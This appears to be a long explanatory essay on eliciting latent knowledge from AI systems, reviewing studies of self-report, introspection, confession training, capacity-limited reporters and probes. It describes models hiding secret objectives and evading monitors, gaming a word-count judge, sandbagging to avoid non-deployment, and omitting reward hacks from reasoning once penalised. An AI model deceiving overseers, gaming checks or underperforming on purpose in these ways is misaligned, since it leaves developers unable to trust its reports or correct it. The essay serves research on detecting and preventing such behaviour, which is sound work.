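*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) gives a reason to expect cases like this. An honest reporter has to specify a map from the AI's states of the world to the human's, while a copying reporter needs only the human's own model. That model may be short if people learned it by searching for simple explanations of their experience, but nothing similar keeps the map short. The pay-for-itself scheme doesn't seem to help. Christiano calls the argument shaky and recommends testing it on specific examples.

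The same reasoning counts against keeping information about people out of the trunk. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) points out that the trunk would pick up facts about people from anything they make. Even if it didn't, a reporter could infer how people see the world from the labelled answers. Christiano is also uneasy about a safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from increasingly capable systems.

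Developers could instead try to detect a human model inside the reporter. Some entrants in the ELK contest proposed training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalising the reporter if that model succeeded. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could contain a scrambled human model that would be hard to adapt to other tasks. The test is even less informative in a two-headed model, because the trunk's activations would help to predict human behaviour even if the answering head was honest.

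One strategy in the ELK report, a relative of the pay-for-itself scheme, has the reporter's parameters do "double duty" by also helping to describe the predictor. A direct translator contains a lot of information about how the predictor represents the world, so the two together might have a short description. This fails if the predictor is already simple, like a simulation of atoms that all obey the same few laws, because sharing parameters can then barely shorten the description. But a predictor of the real world can't be quite that simple, because it also has to include the fact that the room contains people, and what people are like. The presence of humans in the predictor might therefore make ELK easier.

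Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the strategy. A human simulator specifies how people answer questions just as completely as a direct translator does, so it saves as many bits on the human part of the predictor. Those savings cancel, so the direct translator has to make up for the extra bits it needs by saving on the rest of the predictor, as if the predictor contained no people. They expect other attempts to exploit sharing to amount to "treading water" in the same way, though they don't consider the question completely settled.

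Christiano and colleagues also warn against using shared parameters to make the reporter learn faster. Needing fewer examples would leave more room for labelling errors, but sharing may make the wrong reporter faster to learn. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so in the invented example, specifying the honest head would take at least 9,000 labels, while 500 might be enough for the copying head. They suspect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data in any case, because ELK is hardest when translation is complex compared with the predictor.

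### Frozen heads, drifting copies and joint training

Whether there is really only one knower depends on which weights the developers share and which they go on training.

Developers might train the predictor first, freeze it, and then train only a new answering head. The ELK report's more detailed model has this structure, with a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state but has its own parameters. Freezing keeps the predictor's knowledge unchanged, so the predictor and reporter still count as one knower as long as the head is too small to learn much about the world. A larger head could store the 2% prior and the likelihood ratio of 50 from the door example, which would make it a second knower. Freezing also means the predictor is never trained on questions, so it may not have learned how labellers would answer them, although the head could still infer this from what the predictor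 knows about people.

Another option is to copy the whole predictor and fine-tune the copy on questions, as developers of activation oracles often do. The copy starts with the same knowledge as the original, but each training step can add knowledge that the original lacks or damage knowledge that was copied from it. If the original also continues training, it learns things that the copy doesn't. The developers then have two models with different weights and different knowledge. Their shared origin may make it easier for the copy to interpret the original's activations, but the copy's answers can still come from what it learned after the split.

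Joint training comes closest to a single knower. Errors on both tasks adjust the same trunk, so a prior learned from questions about burglaries can also be used to forecast footage. Some features of the trunk may still serve only the answering head and have no effect on the forecasts. The system also differs from the predictor that developers would have trained without the questions, so its answers are poor evidence of what that predictor would have believed. The ELK problem statement allows this, since its conditions apply to the combined model. But training on questions directly encourages the trunk to model the people who write the answers, and an instrumental head needs such a model.

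If the predictor is a language model, it doesn't need a second head, because it can make predictions and answer questions through the same output. Developers can train the model to report on itself, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) does by adding an honest persona to the model being investigated.

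## Models trained to report on themselves

When the same language model acts and reports, the owner knows whose knowledge is behind an answer, but the report can still fail in two ways. The model may lack *access* to its own state, so that its reports are guesses, or it may lack *willingness* and say something other than what it has found. A student asked which chapters she has read lacks access if she can't remember, and lacks willingness if she remembers but falsely claims to have read them all.

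Most experiments test only access or only willingness. Researchers who study access usually ask about things a model has no reason to hide, such as which part of its network responds to city names. Those who study willingness often give the model a secret that it can reread at any time.

### Does a model explain itself best?

Binder and colleagues (2024) did early work on whether a language model can describe its own pattern of outputs using access to itself that no outside observer has. Song and colleagues (2025) took up the sceptical view that a capable model may only have learned to predict itself from the outside, as it might predict any other model.

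One way to find out is to train two models to explain the same target and compare them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this mainly with versions of Llama and Qwen that have about 8 billion parameters. They asked three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a given feature, meaning a direction in the target's activations? The answer might be "city names".
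- What happens to the target's output if researchers replace some of its activations with ones from another sentence? A model completing "Paris is the capital of" might switch from France to Italy when it receives activations from a sentence about Rome.
- Would the target answer a multiple-choice question differently without the line "Hint: A" at the end?

The correct answers come from experiments on the target. If *T(M, q)* is the experimental result for question *q* about target *M*, training minimises

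loss = −E[log *p*(*T(M, q)* | *q*)]

where *p* is the probability that the explaining model gives to that result. A human simulator would gain little from this signal, because *T* measures what the network does and not what a person believes about it.

| Question | Same model, trained | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (judge's score out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
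| Predict the effect of replaced activations (exact match) | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Predict the effect of removing the hint (exact match) | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Llama is the target in the first row and Qwen in the other two. In every row, the trained model explains itself better than the other model explains it, but training makes a much bigger difference than being the same model. Without training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change.

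Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores for describing its own activations, depending on the test, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

It's less clear that the advantage comes from being the same model. An earlier version of Llama described the target's features just as well, scoring 77. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 64, but rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its activations and the target's. Similar activations seem to help, and a closely related model can have those too. None of the trained models was strictly explaining itself, because Li, Guo and colleagues kept the target fixed and fine-tuned a copy of it. The copy therefore already differed somewhat from the model it described.

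These results support the claim that a model can learn to read a network like its own, but they are weaker evidence for trusting what it says about a vault. Researchers could find the answer to every question by experiment, and the model gained nothing by hiding it. Even so, Qwen was wrong about replaced activations in more than a third of cases. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that a system that understands itself better may be more able to deceive people, so improving a model's access to its own knowledge without making it more willing to report that knowledge honestly could make matters worse.

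### Injected thoughts

A model's remarks about its inner state may be plausible inventions, and conversation alone can't reveal whether they are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) got around this by taking the pattern of activations that represents a known concept, adding it to the model's activations during a conversation, and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

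When Lindsey injected a concept into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the model detected and named it in about 20% of trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant that its later training had shaped, so they attribute the ability largely to that training rather than to the earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text.

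Noticing an injected concept is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that the models often detected something odd but could not identify what it was. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

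This is a small version of the bluffing student. The model can detect only that its state has changed, and it fills in the rest with something likely. If the vault's AI worked like this, its owner would have more reason to believe "something is wrong with the camera feed" than a detailed account of the fault, even if both came in the same confident sentence.

Training can extend this kind of access. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters that learned to report injected concepts, including some that had not appeared in its training. It correctly answered, for example, "I detect an injected thought about volcano." The training was possible because the researchers had chosen the concepts themselves and could grade every answer. Developers who want to know what a model has concluded about a diamond can't grade its reports this way. Unlike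 a thought about volcanoes, that conclusion may also be something the model was rewarded for concealing.

### Admitting a hidden objective

Researchers can study whether a model is willing to report what it knows by asking about information it can easily access. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a task, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference. The system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, also contained a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines even when it cost far more, and told the model to keep this confidential. When the researchers later asked about its objectives, the model could refer back to the prompt.

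The unmodified model always denied having a secret objective. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 770 very short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the model answered a factual question incorrectly, then admitted the answer was false when the user asked whether it was true. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so. None of the conversations involved secret objectives or instructions to conceal anything.

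The habit carried over to tasks that lasted 20 to 150 turns. The F1 score for detection, which is high only if a method finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. The model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the secret objective, depending on the task, compared with none before training. In three of the four tasks, these figures stayed the same when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip.

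The fine-tuned model had become more willing to report its instructions, but it still pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before and evaded an AI monitor just as often. Its confessions described what it had been told to do, whether or not it had managed to do it. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about secret objectives, partly because some objectives, like the choice of airline, weren't obviously harmful.

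Anthropic researchers tested a wider range of techniques in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, using five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. General fine-tuning for honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. The researchers also asked models to classify their own statements as lies or not. The models achieved an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing would give 0.5. Models trained to lie could still recognise their lies when asked separately, which suggests the training had not given them a consistent strategy of deception.

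That is good news about current models, but only if the test models were lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, show that many models trained to lie for such experiments don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has come to believe the false statement, its denial is sincere, and a researcher who counts that denial as unwillingness to tell the truth is mistaken. To avoid this mistake, Cooney and colleagues built 13 test models whose written reasoning shows what they believe.

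Detectors trained on one kind of lie may not recognise another. In a separate study published by Anthropic, models fine-tuned to answer "did you lie?" did barely better on unfamiliar kinds of lie than models that were only given a prompt, and larger models given only a prompt often outperformed the fine-tuned ones. The researchers add that a lie detector judges assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

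### A reward for the confession alone

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what an honest admission looks like. OpenAI has tried paying for honesty instead, through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and learns to produce outputs that score well. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments with a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces two outputs. The first is its answer to the user. The second is a *confession*, which the model writes when a system message asks for one. It has three parts:

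1. a list of the instructions and constraints that the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them
3. a list of uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

One reward model scores the answer on qualities such as correctness, style and safety, and another scores the confession only on honesty. The two rewards stay separate, so a model that cheats on a programming test and then confesses keeps whatever reward it got by cheating and gets another for the confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and collect the reward.

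OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If a model broke its instructions in a fifth of its responses, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues hope that using the same weights for the answer and the confession helps with these failures of access, because the model can attend to the activations from its original answer as it confesses, including reasoning it never put into words. They have not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work than about another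 model's.

Another experiment used a judge that the model could fool. Users asked for letters with sentences of set lengths, such as 12 words and then 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. The judge's scores for the letters became less accurate during training. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

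A judge that can't find a violation may still be able to confirm one when the model points it out. But anyone can check how many words a sentence contains by counting them.

### When the judge can't check

The case for confessions rests on a comparison of two probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission, and *d* the probability that it accepts a false claim of compliance. If the judge's approval is all that matters, honesty pays when

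*a* > *d*

Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming problem where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns reward more often. In its confession, though, the model can show exactly how the trick worked. Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the judge confirms the admission more than half the time. Barak and colleagues also expect an honest account to take less effort than an elaborate lie.

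But a lie can be simple. Suppose the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The AI can say "I followed all my instructions," and the footage will support it. The judge might accept this lie with probability 0.99 but the true explanation with probability only 0.80, since the truth sounds like a mistake or a fantasy. Honesty then lowers the AI's expected reward by 0.19.

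OpenAI points out that confession training doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether the model complied. That makes it cheap to run, but it also means that a judge who is confidently wrong will reward the wrong confessions. The reward will produce honesty in the transistor case only if another condition holds.

One possibility is that the model doesn't know what the judge can check. Imagine that the judge would catch a false denial in 30% of tampering cases and accept it in the rest, and that it accepts any honest admission with probability 0.80. A model that can't tell these cases apart earns 0.70 by always denying and 0.80 by always admitting, so it should admit. If it can tell them apart, it does better by confessing only where the judge would catch it:

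0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.94

Its confessions would then look excellent in every test where someone could check them. It would be what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. This argument for honesty is therefore weakest for models that understand their judges well, though developers can work against this by giving the judge more computing power than the model.

Alternatively, honesty may become a habit that extends beyond the cases used to train it. The 770 conversations in *Spilling the Beans* are encouraging because admitting a wrong answer about history is very different from admitting a plan to send a user's location to a stranger. But the researchers could check both admissions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would admit a secret that nobody could verify. Developers could get closer to that case by secretly planting opportunities to cheat and rewarding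 the model for reporting them. However, a model that recognised the planted cases could confess only to those. Barak and colleagues would reduce this risk by asking for confessions throughout ordinary training, which is feasible because the judge doesn't need correct labels.

In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a violation rather than just express uncertainty about it. But confessions seemed to get worse in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they are interesting because a judge can check a wrong answer much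 more easily than a motive.

A confession may also leave out something nobody thought to ask about. Its fixed structure makes it easier to grade, but Barak and colleagues expect a model's written reasoning to be better at revealing such surprises.

### When admissions cost reward

A Google training run is an example of what happens without separate rewards. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. In this run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning, so a model that wrote openly about a shortcut could lose reward for it. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

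Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the figures, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

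Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, even though its solutions were getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Despite the penalty, the model was still mentioning nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. The effect may also vary between developers. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out the passage and notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

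The penalty gave the model a reason to leave things out, so the result may partly reflect a loss of willingness to report. It may also reflect a loss of access, because written reasoning is part of how a model works out its answer. The penalty might have taught the model to take shortcuts without ever putting them into words, which would leave a later confession with less to draw on. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning at all, so this loss of access may not be severe.

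Confession training avoids Google's mistake by never letting an admission reduce the reward for the answer. But that protection covers only training. If developers compared several versions of a model and released the one that confessed to the fewest violations, they would favour versions that behave well but also versions that don't report their violations. The same could happen if they repeatedly retrained a model until it reported no violations.

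Punishing dishonesty carries a related risk. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, examines training a model against an imperfect lie detector, which may make the model more honest or teach it to deceive in ways the detector misses. Training reduced deception when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, when the model learned from existing answers rather than from ones it generated during training, and when a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Developers can control the last two conditions directly, but they can measure the proportion of lies caught only on lies they can identify by other means.

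## A reporter with limited size or computing time

Confession training tries to make a capable model honest. Developers could instead use a *capacity cap*, a limit or penalty on the reporter's size or computing time, to make the reporter so weak that it has little of its own to withhold. In theory, a reporter too weak to reason can only pass on what it finds in the predictor's state. It couldn't know much better than it says, so premise 3 of the regress argument would fail and nobody would need a second reporter to read the first.

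If one number in the predictor's state is high when the diamond is on its pedestal and low when it isn't, a minimal reporter can answer "yes" when that number is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This reporter is too small to model how burglaries work or what labellers tend to believe.

### What a powerful reporter can invent

Most facts won't be this easy to read. Christiano and colleagues expect ELK to be hardest when a familiar concept like "diamond" is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. A reporter needs a lot of capacity to compute such a function, but they warn that a reporter with that much capacity can easily "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for.

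A critic on an online forum uses an idea from mathematical logic to explain how this could happen. The critic treats the reporter as a dictionary that links human words to parts of the predictor's network. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the taught answers come out true. The intended one links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled one might link it to the representation of eggs and adjust the other entries to fit. The number of scrambled dictionaries that fit the taught answers is likely to grow as the network gets larger relative to the number of those answers. Only the human teacher gives feedback on the dictionary, whereas speakers of either language can object to mistakes in a translation between two living languages.

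More examples would expose many accidental matches. But a capable reporter could build a new dictionary for each question by predicting the teacher's answer and then searching for an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. Any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, by Gödel's completeness theorem. The reporter's answers would always be correct under its dictionary, but the owner would learn nothing about the vault from them.

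Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers often conclude that a network implements an algorithm if they can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. They showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions a suitable map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it.

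The researchers also trained maps on language models whose task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The most flexible maps fitted an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained models with random parameters. Linear maps, which are limited to weighted sums of activations, came close to a perfect fit only on a fully trained model.

The theorem alone is weak evidence about real reporters, because the maps it relies on may be extremely overfitted and fail on new inputs. The experiments are more worrying, because the researchers scored the maps on held-out examples. An untrained network still carries its input in scrambled form, and a powerful enough map can unscramble it and compute the answer itself. Developers could check a cap on the reporter's size or computing time in the same way, by training the reporter on an untrained predictor.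 If it still scores well, it isn't relying on anything the predictor has learned. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

### Reasoning in general and simulating a human

Developers might want a cap to keep the reporter from reasoning at all, or only to keep it from simulating a human.

Preventing all reasoning is nearly impossible. In the door example, the reporter needed only two stored numbers and a little arithmetic to reach its 50%. A cap tight enough to prevent that would also stop the reporter from searching the predictor's points in space for a diamond, which takes far more steps. A cap can, however, prevent long chains of reasoning, which are the most likely way for a reporter to learn much more than it says.

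Even so, the cap might not rule out the human simulator. The simulator may never work out where the diamond really is, in which case a second reporter would find no hidden conclusion inside it. A cap that left only the human simulator would end the regress, but the simulator would still report to the owner that a stolen diamond was safe.

The penalties in the ELK report are attempts to exclude the human simulator. Training minimises

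error on the training questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When perfect labels leave the translator and the simulator tied on error, training favours whichever has the smaller penalty.

### Penalties on size and time

A penalty on size seems to favour the translator, because it only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to include a whole model of the human. Developers could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, since the translator would then need only a few definitions.

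However, as in the earlier comparison of bit counts, the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, while the simulator doesn't. This growth has no obvious limit, even for a single question. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

A penalty on computing time favors the translator over the simulator only if the translator is faster. The simulator has to run human inference to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. But in a large predictor, that lookup may involve a huge number of nodes, so the translator may not be faster.

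Suppose that translation takes *n* steps for a predictor of size *n*, and that simulating a human always takes 1,000. A cap of *c* steps selects translation only if

*n* ≤ *c* < 1,000

| Predictor size *n* | Steps to translate | Steps to simulate | Effect of a cap of 500 | Caps that select translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | Only translation fits | 100 to 999 |
| 900 | 900 | 1,000 | Neither fits | 900 to 999 |
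| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Neither fits | None |

At *n* = 10,000, any cap that allows translation also allows simulation. A penalty would be worse than a cap because it would favour the simulator. The same reasoning applies to size, measured in bits of description instead of steps. A cap can therefore work while the predictor is simple compared with human thought, but owners most need a reporter when the predictor is more complex than that.

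Nobody knows when real systems would reach that point. The ELK report suggests that they might reach it later because they are messy. As a rough illustration, a method that works on a tidy Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters might keep working on a realistic AI system with up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

### The same problem in the Game of Life

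Christiano and colleagues make the argument more exact in their Game of Life example, where the humans see only cell counts for 1,000-by-1,000 blocks. The humans explain the changing counts with a few types of object. For example, type B has a size of 3 and moves back and forth, while type D has a size of 5 and moves diagonally at speed 1.

The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each type and compare it with the grid cell by cell, so its length and running time both grow in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave. If a type D object had a million cells, the translator would have to specify all of them, but the humans' rule could still be that the object moves diagonally at speed 1.

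The analysis assumes that these rules grow more slowly than the patterns. It also assumes that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the time needed to check a story against the observations grows more slowly too. For large enough objects, simulation can then be both shorter and faster than translation. Neither penalty therefore works as a worst-case guarantee, but this isn't evidence that real predictors fit these assumptions.

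### Why time offers more hope than size

If the reporter's size is limited, a larger predictor only hurts the translator, by making it longer. If computing time is limited, a larger predictor also helps the translator somewhat, because it does more inference to forecast the footage. The translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to start again from the observations.

The fixed figure of 1,000 steps for the simulator is also doubtful. Exact inference about the real world can be impossibly slow, for example when it requires working out the contents of an encrypted message. Suppose some training questions would take a simulator 1,000,000 steps to answer correctly. With *n* = 10,000, any cap from 10,000 to 999,999 steps would again select translation.

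Such questions are hard to find. People have to know the right answers, perhaps because they staged the events themselves, and the translator has to succeed where a fast simulator fails. Questions about encrypted messages don't help if the predictor can't read the messages either. The simulator may also have shortcuts that save it as much time as translation would. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset that meets these conditions, and they leave it for further research.

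Trainers could make simulation take more computation by checking whether answers are consistent across many inputs. A bad reporter would then need a story that stays consistent whichever inputs the trainers compare. The ELK report likens this to a complexity theory result showing that coordinating a false story can be far harder for provers who can't communicate than for a single prover.

A bad reporter may be able to approximate the predictor with a much smaller model. To fake consistent answers, the reporter has to find where the human's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But if the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal enough of the human's mistakes. Running that model many times would still take far less computation than translation.

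A time penalty could help even if honesty isn't quite the fastest strategy. The fastest reporter might contain a direct translator along with other tricks, and developers could then try to extract the translator. Christiano and colleagues think better penalties could plausibly bring this about, but put the chance below 50%.

### Answering before the footage is finished

Trainers can also use the order of the predictor's computation, which produces the forecast footage last. The simulator needs that footage, while the translator needs only the earlier results that represent the diamond. Trainers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the activations it reads. They would have to penalize the reporter's own computation as well, or it could read the raw inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

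Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The predictor takes 400 steps to compute the theft and 1,000 to compute the rip, and either reporter needs another 50. The translator can report that the diamond is gone after 450 steps in total. The simulator needs 1,050 because its answer depends on whether a viewer will see the rip.

Now suppose the robber first alters the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After 200 steps, the predictor has worked out that viewers will see nothing wrong, but not whether the theft will happen. A bad reporter can already answer, in 250 steps, that the diamond is safe. It stops as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that the human will think so. If this rule ever saves time on the training questions, training may favour it over honesty.

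Because the penalties have different weaknesses, Christiano and colleagues would in practice train many reporters with different combinations of them and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter described tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails on hard cases will most likely say what a human would have said, so an alarm that no human would have raised deserves attention. This reasoning would no longer hold if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

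### Proposals from the ELK contest

The 2022 contest produced more ways to restrict a reporter. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals it thought overcame all the counterexamples it had listed. It also awarded 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Proposals to reward varied answers earned only honourable mentions. They fail against a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Capping computing time doesn't help, because the random choice adds few steps to simulation. If it adds 10 steps to the 1,000 in the example above, the total is 1,010, still far below the 10,000 that translation takes.

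Other entrants restricted what the reporter could read, how its answers could change, or what they had to be useful for. These ideas met counterexamples too:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Penalise the reporter for each activation it reads | Fewer activations may be enough to tell what a human will believe than to tell what is true |
| Let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations | The predictor may store the same fact in different places on different occasions, so an honest reporter can't find it |
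| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressor may simulate a human and keep only what that human would conclude |
| Penalise answers that change sharply between similar states | A tiny change in the state, like adding the word "not", may stand for a large change in the world |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | The reporter may hide messages in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
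| Train reporters for a series of ever more complex predictors, keeping each change to the reporter small | A predictor may acquire a new way of modelling the world, and adding a human simulator for it may be a smaller change than adding a translator |

Some of these proposals would still make dishonesty harder. For instance, the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that a compressor could simulate a human with a feasible amount of computation, since the most obvious method involves listing every possible world.

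### Evidence from simple readers

A *linear probe* is the extreme case of a capped reporter. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe that reads 4,000 activations has about 4,000 parameters and can't carry out a chain of reasoning, so it can't simulate a person. It could still mislead if the predictor already represents what a person will think. Christiano and colleagues mention the danger of finding a neuron that means "human thinks there is a diamond", though they suggest that researchers might recognise it by its relationships to other neurons.

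Even a small reader may learn answers instead of reading them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by also training probes on random labels, which a probe can learn only by itself. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. But restricting the probe to a linear one lowered accuracy on the harder task of finding which words in a sentence depend on which.

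The measure is less clear for more flexible readers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a reader that identified parts of speech with about 94% accuracy but also scored 74% on random labels. By this measure it was the least selective reader in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that success with random labels comes only from the reader. They argued that, if it did, the reader should be able to learn the labels from any activations.

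Researchers still use such controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the warning that high accuracy may reflect a probe's own capacity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. A probe could have scored well just by recognising how early in the reasoning a state occurred. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

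Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to the SmartVault problem. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". In one of their 12 datasets, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method achieved an AUROC of 0.79, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between probes trained on Bob's mistakes (0.53) and probes trained on Alice's correct answers (0.87).

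Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's wrong output. This fits the idea of penalising reporters that rely on what the model computes in its later layers. But Mallen and colleagues chose simple rules for most of Bob's mistakes and knew all the right answers, so their results are only modest evidence about a system that has learned things no human knows.

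More recent studies use simple readers, such as probes, alongside activation oracles, which are full language models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applied both to models that denied having a hidden goal, but warns that the results aren't directly comparable because an oracle is much more expressive than a probe. The researchers otherwise relied on probes, partly because oracles need far more computing power to run. They also worried that an oracle shares so much machinery with the model it reads that the two might be able to collude.

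An expressive reader can also contain an answer that it doesn't give. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuned oracles failed to report a concept hidden in another model's activations. But linear probes trained on the oracles' own activations identified the concept from five options with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the oracles contained information that their answers left out. The case is artificial, but it shows the kind of gap that premise 3 describes.

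Such comparisons depend on how researchers use each reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an activation oracle with one generic request and at a layer it wasn't trained on. It also tested the *logit lens*, a simple method that turns activations directly into a list of likely words, at only one layer. Such simple readers did markedly better in another benchmark, where researchers read many layers and used a language model to turn the words into concepts. But part of that improvement came from adding a capable model, which a cap is supposed to avoid.

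### What a weak reporter leaves out

If the owner asks whether someone forced the vault door, a reporter that can only look things up may find no answer. It could report that the lock opened without a key code and that the door hangs out of line, but only if the owner thought to ask about the lock and the door's position. The owner would then have to work out from those facts whether someone forced the door.

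A person can put two facts together. But the evidence of camera tampering might be spread over thousands of facts about memory and transistors, none of them suspicious alone, and no person could combine them all. The strictest limits on a reporter's size or computing time can also make it miss explicit knowledge. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a reporter as simple as a linear probe may not find them.

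A looser cap would let the reporter recover more of this knowledge, but it would also allow a reporter with its own priors and, if the predictor is large enough, the human simulator. Developers could instead keep the reporter weak and pass its answers to a stronger model that does the reasoning. People could read the facts given to the stronger model, but its conclusions would rest partly on its own knowledge, and the owner would need some reason to trust them.

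## A separate copy trained to read the predictor's activations

An activation oracle is a single strong model that both reads the predictor's activations and reasons about them. Its developers don't limit what it knows, so its reports could easily be less accurate than its knowledge. To trust it, they have to show through training and tests that it reports what it concludes.

### How an oracle is built

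The usual recipe comes from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The target is the model whose activations the researchers want to read. For open models such as Llama and Qwen, the recipe has five steps:

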